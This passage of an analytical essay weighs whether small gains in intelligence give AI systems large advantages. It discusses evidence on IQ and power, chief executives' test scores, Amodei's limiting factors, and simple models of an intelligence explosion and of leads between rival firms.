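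Advantages can also compound. A sum that grows by 8 per cent a year for fifty years ends up about 1.6 times as large as the same sum growing by 7 per cent. Even without compounding, a small saving can matter a lot when profit margins are thin, as in Gwern's example of shipping companies. If a company spends 97 cents to earn each dollar, cutting its costs by 1.5 per cent raises its profit by nearly half.

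Finally, a company can run many copies of an AI system. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and a day of research work takes a model about 500,000 tokens, so the company could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, and it assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's. Many of the copies would also duplicate each other's work. Still, a million copies of a system only slightly better than the best human researcher would have a very large advantage.

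### Cognitive ability and power

Grace points out that the cleverest people mostly don't run the world, as we might expect them to if small differences in thinking grew into large advantages this easily. Americans with an IQ of 130 apparently earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. Elected politicians score somewhat, but not dramatically, above average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. Grace also notes that many people who become rich and famous through cognitive skill, such as comedians and songwriters, do so by displaying it rather than using it to make decisions.

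Pay measures what people get for themselves, which may be much less than what they contribute. A chemist who invents a valuable drug may receive an ordinary salary, while millions of patients benefit. Grace's figures are therefore better evidence that intelligence gives people little personal power than that it achieves little.

Grace attributes human power mostly to shared knowledge and cooperation. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Grace concludes that we shouldn't expect an AI system somewhat cleverer than a person to outdo a whole society. Its power would also depend on whether people let it own property, sign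 contracts or keep what it earned.

But Grace adds an exception that has become more important since 2022. If no person can solve a problem, a whole society may not be able to solve it either. The first system that can solve it is then only slightly better than the best person, but better at that problem than everyone put together. Some of the mathematical results of 2026 look like examples of this. A single better mind matters much less in the many real projects, including the Manhattan Project, where thousands of ordinary specialists can divide most of the work among themselves.

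### What the Swedish test scores show

Barak and Edelman support their scepticism with figures from a study by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues, which show how Swedish men in various occupations scored on the army's entrance tests.

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, in thousands of kronor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
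| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

The heads of large firms earn three times as much as doctors but score lower on cognitive tests. Barak and Edelman argue that if leading a company depended mainly on processing information well, chief executives would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers. They don't, and Barak and Edelman see this as support for their view that AI will have little advantage at running companies.

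The comparison with 3 standard deviations is too demanding. The Swedish test reports scores from 1 to 9, with an average of about 5 and a standard deviation of about 2, so a group in which every man got the top score would be only 2 standard deviations above the mean. An average of 3 would be surprising on any test unless firms chose their leaders for cognitive ability alone. If the heads of large firms were the top one in a thousand men on some mixture of traits, such as confidence, energy, contacts and cognitive ability, they would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean on that mixture, assuming a bell curve. If cognitive ability had a correlation of 0.25 with the mixture, they would average 0.25 × 3.4 = 0.85 standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability, which is the Swedish figure. So the data are consistent with cognitive ability being one useful trait among several.

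An occupation's average score also depends on how people enter it. Medical schools select students largely by their marks, so doctors would score highly even if their daily work needed no unusual intelligence. Firms have no such filter for chief executives. Barak and Edelman find it implausible that firms would do better with cleverer leaders, because firms pay these leaders so much and so have good reason to choose well. This is reasonable, but chief executives' scores rise with the size of the firm, which suggests that ability helps people either run large firms or get chosen to run them.

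A more basic problem is that all these men have human brains. Gwern argues that the absolute range of human intelligence is very small, so we may learn little about a mind far outside that range by comparing people within it. Similarly, a van would help postal workers deliver more mail, even though differences in their running speed hardly affect how much they deliver.

Grace replies that the human range isn't always narrow. In chess, about 2,000 rating points separate the best and worst players, while perhaps 400 to 2,800 separate an amateur from someone who moves at random. If people differ that much and the more capable still don't take over, a narrow range can't be the reason. But chess ratings mostly reflect years of practice at one game, and people with little talent for it can avoid playing, so the ratings don't show how widely people differ in general ability. Nobody has ever observed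 a much more capable mind, so neither side's evidence measures what one could do in a leader's job.

### People with AI tools

The evidence about leaders compares people with other people, but Barak and Edelman think an AI system's real rivals will be people who have AI tools. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing with a firm run entirely by AI. Both can design products equally well, so the second firm's only advantage is whatever an AI chief executive adds.

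Grace makes the same point with art. A system that made pictures by itself in late 2022 would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of 2022 who used an image generator. The autonomous system would still have some advantages, because it could take account of the final goal in every part of its work and use its abilities as smoothly as people use their own memories. Grace expects this smoothness to matter mainly in brief tasks. For example, being able to multiply large numbers mentally may save someone money on groceries, but it matters less when buying a house, because anyone doing that will take the time to find a calculator.

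This reply depends on people continuing to improve on what AI systems do alone. Barak and Edelman note that teams of people and chess programs regularly beat programs playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s, before programs became too strong for people to help. If running a firm goes the same way, the human chief executive will either approve whatever the AI advisers recommend or make the firm perform worse. The firm's owners might still prefer a person, because they can't be sure what an AI system is aiming at. Grace counts this lack of trust as a serious disadvantage for AI systems that are only slightly better than people with tools.

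### Marginal returns to intelligence

Even without rivals, a better mind may achieve little if something else is holding the work up. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once it has run out of planes, more pilots don't help, so economists would say that the marginal return to pilots is low. Amodei proposes that we also ask about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. He lists five things that can limit these returns and suggests how most of those limits could loosen over time.

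| Limiting factor | Example | How it might loosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | New laboratory methods replace animal experiments |
| Need for data | Physicists lack the measurements to choose between theories | Better planning speeds up a bigger particle accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems; the chemistry of the body | Tools such as gene editing make biology easier to study, though chaos remains |
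| Constraints from humans | Laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials | Better science makes some trials cheaper or unnecessary |
| Physical laws | Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy | They don't |

Suppose a research project takes twelve years, eight spent thinking and four spent waiting for experiments. A mind that thought instantly would still need four years, so faster thinking alone could make the project at most three times as fast. If that mind also invented a method that halved the waiting, the project would take two years, six times as fast. This is why Amodei expects factors such as waiting for experiments to heavily limit what intelligent systems can achieve at first, and expects those systems to then find more and more ways around them.

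He is most optimistic about biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often, because the same few people tend to make them repeatedly and many could have been made earlier. For example, biologists learned of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

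The CRISPR delay does look like a missed idea. But Amodei picks his examples from discoveries that worked, and a fair test would also count the promising ideas that clever people pursued for years without success. He also runs a company that sells AI. His list of limits is more convincing than his tenfold estimate and doesn't depend on it.

### When AI improves AI

Self-improvement is a special case because a system that improves itself can become better at making further improvements. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The philosopher David Chalmers later identified the assumption this depends on, which he called the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that the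 improved system can design (quoted in Yudkowsky 2013, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*). Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence, since a machine might think faster and faster without thinking any better.

Naam denies the proportionality thesis in his posts. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, an AI system twice as intelligent as the team that built it can design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That is about 70 per cent of the AI system's own level. In a later post, he used a reader's spreadsheet to argue that almost any difficulty that grows faster than intelligence prevents a runaway.

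Gwern finds the 70 per cent figure puzzling, because a program can produce a mind exactly as intelligent as itself by making a copy. The more important objection is that Naam holds resources fixed. Each extra unit of computing may add less intelligence than the last, but the system can use more units. Gwern adds that the improvement can eventually stop, as long as it stops well above the human level. Evolution is a rough parallel. Brains probably gained less and less from each extra neuron, and a cat isn't 11 times as clever as a mouse despite having about 11 times as many neurons. Yet people, who have about 113 times as many neurons as a cat, changed the whole planet.

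Yudkowsky treats this as a question about how much an intelligence gains by using its abilities to become more intelligent. He compares the process to the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. When k was below 1, the reaction died down, and when it reached 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes. For AI, k below 1 would mean that each improvement led to a smaller one, and k well above 1 would mean an intelligence explosion.

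The historical evidence that Yudkowsky collects is mixed. Like Felten, he notes that steady gains in chess took exponentially more computing power. But better methods allowed Deep Rybka 3 to reach a rating about 500 points above that of Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion in 1997, with about a fifth of the computing power. Evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken to reach *Homo erectus*. But scientific papers have multiplied without the world obviously changing faster. Yudkowsky concludes that no single law covers all these cases. He still leans towards an intelligence explosion, partly because people have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their own brains, as an AI system could.

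The philosopher David Thorstad argues against an intelligence explosion by pointing to the falling productivity of research. If AI follows the same pattern as computer chips, its growth should slow down. This is a good reason to reject the word "unquestionably" in I. J. Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't rule one out, because the research effort also grows when AI improves itself.

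### A simple model

Suppose that an AI system does all the research on its own successors, and that doubling its ability doubles the speed at which it works. Let each doubling of ability require d times as much work as the doubling before. Then

time for the next doubling = time for the last one × d / 2

If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones take this long:

| Work for each doubling | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
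| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times the last | 9 months | 4 months | 4 weeks |
| 2 times the last | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3 times the last | 18 months | 5 years | 38 years |

Each gain takes more work than the last in all three rows, but growth slows only in the third. Rising difficulty therefore prevents a runaway only if it rises faster than the system's ability to deal with it. Even in the third row, the system would be about 250 times as capable after fifty years. In Naam's example, reaching level 2 takes four times as much work as reaching level 1, so d is 4 and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Ability then grows by the same amount every year, without exploding or levelling off.

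In the first row, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into four years. Something would stop this. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the time needed to build each generation shrinks towards zero. Chan and colleagues report that large training runs can take three months or more. If building a generation always took some minimum time, growth could still be faster than exponential for a while, but only through bigger improvements in each generation.

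Chan and colleagues use a more general version of the model, in which r is the growth in research effort relative to the growth in difficulty. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. Estimates from three areas of AI research put r between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average figures, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first took four and a half months, AI would be progressing ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half.

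These estimates are very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90 per cent interval for r includes values below 1. The average figures also imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. But researchers often duplicate each other's work, and Ord's version of the formula assumes that doubling their number less than doubles the pace. Computing power grew quickly in the same years, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from better hardware, a bias Chan and colleagues acknowledge. They add that if the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that improvements in software alone can't cause an explosion.

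Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask instead whether acceleration is already sustaining itself while people still do part of the work. For that to happen, each extra point on their measure of AI capability would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimate that the increase is 9 per cent per point and rising. So the feedback was probably still too weak in September 2026, though it could become strong enough once AI does all of the research. AI was nonetheless progressing very fast at the time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that progress can be rapid without feeding on itself, and can begin to feed on itself before anyone sees it speed up.

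Amodei expected in 2024 that AI would probably build better AI, but that this would affect other sciences less than people imagine because of the other limiting factors. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that nobody can be confident those factors can't be bypassed. In a 2026 essay that Lockwood quotes, Amodei wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its successors on its own. This forecast does not cover how much that feedback loop would speed up medicine.

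Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from broad ones that are useful across the economy. A system could improve very quickly at the first without improving much at the second. Its r might be well above 1 while the improvements have little effect on cancer research.

### Advantage over rivals and gains in results

The two meanings of "advantage" differ most clearly in contests over a fixed prize. Grace imagines brilliant AI prosecutors facing brilliant AI defence lawyers, with trials ending much as they do now. If only one side had such a lawyer, it would win far more cases, but the courts wouldn't necessarily become better at finding the truth. So Premise 4 is false for the side with the better lawyer but may still be true for the courts.

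A better answer can also bring large benefits without a lasting advantage. If an AI system found a cheap treatment for Alzheimer's disease and its makers published the formula, tens of millions of people could benefit while the makers gained no lasting lead. The comparison with people who have AI tools matters much less here. It may show that an autonomous system would have little power over people, but the treatment would help patients just as much whether it came from such a system or from a scientist who used one.

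Faster progress would also widen the gaps between rivals, as Ord points out. If one company is always three months behind another and AI ability doubles every four and a half months, the leader's systems are about 1.6 times as capable as the follower's. If progress becomes ten times as fast and the lag stays the same, the leader's systems are about 100 times as capable. How much that lead would matter depends on the contest. It might be decisive within days in breaking into computer systems, but in developing a drug both companies would still have to wait for clinical trials.
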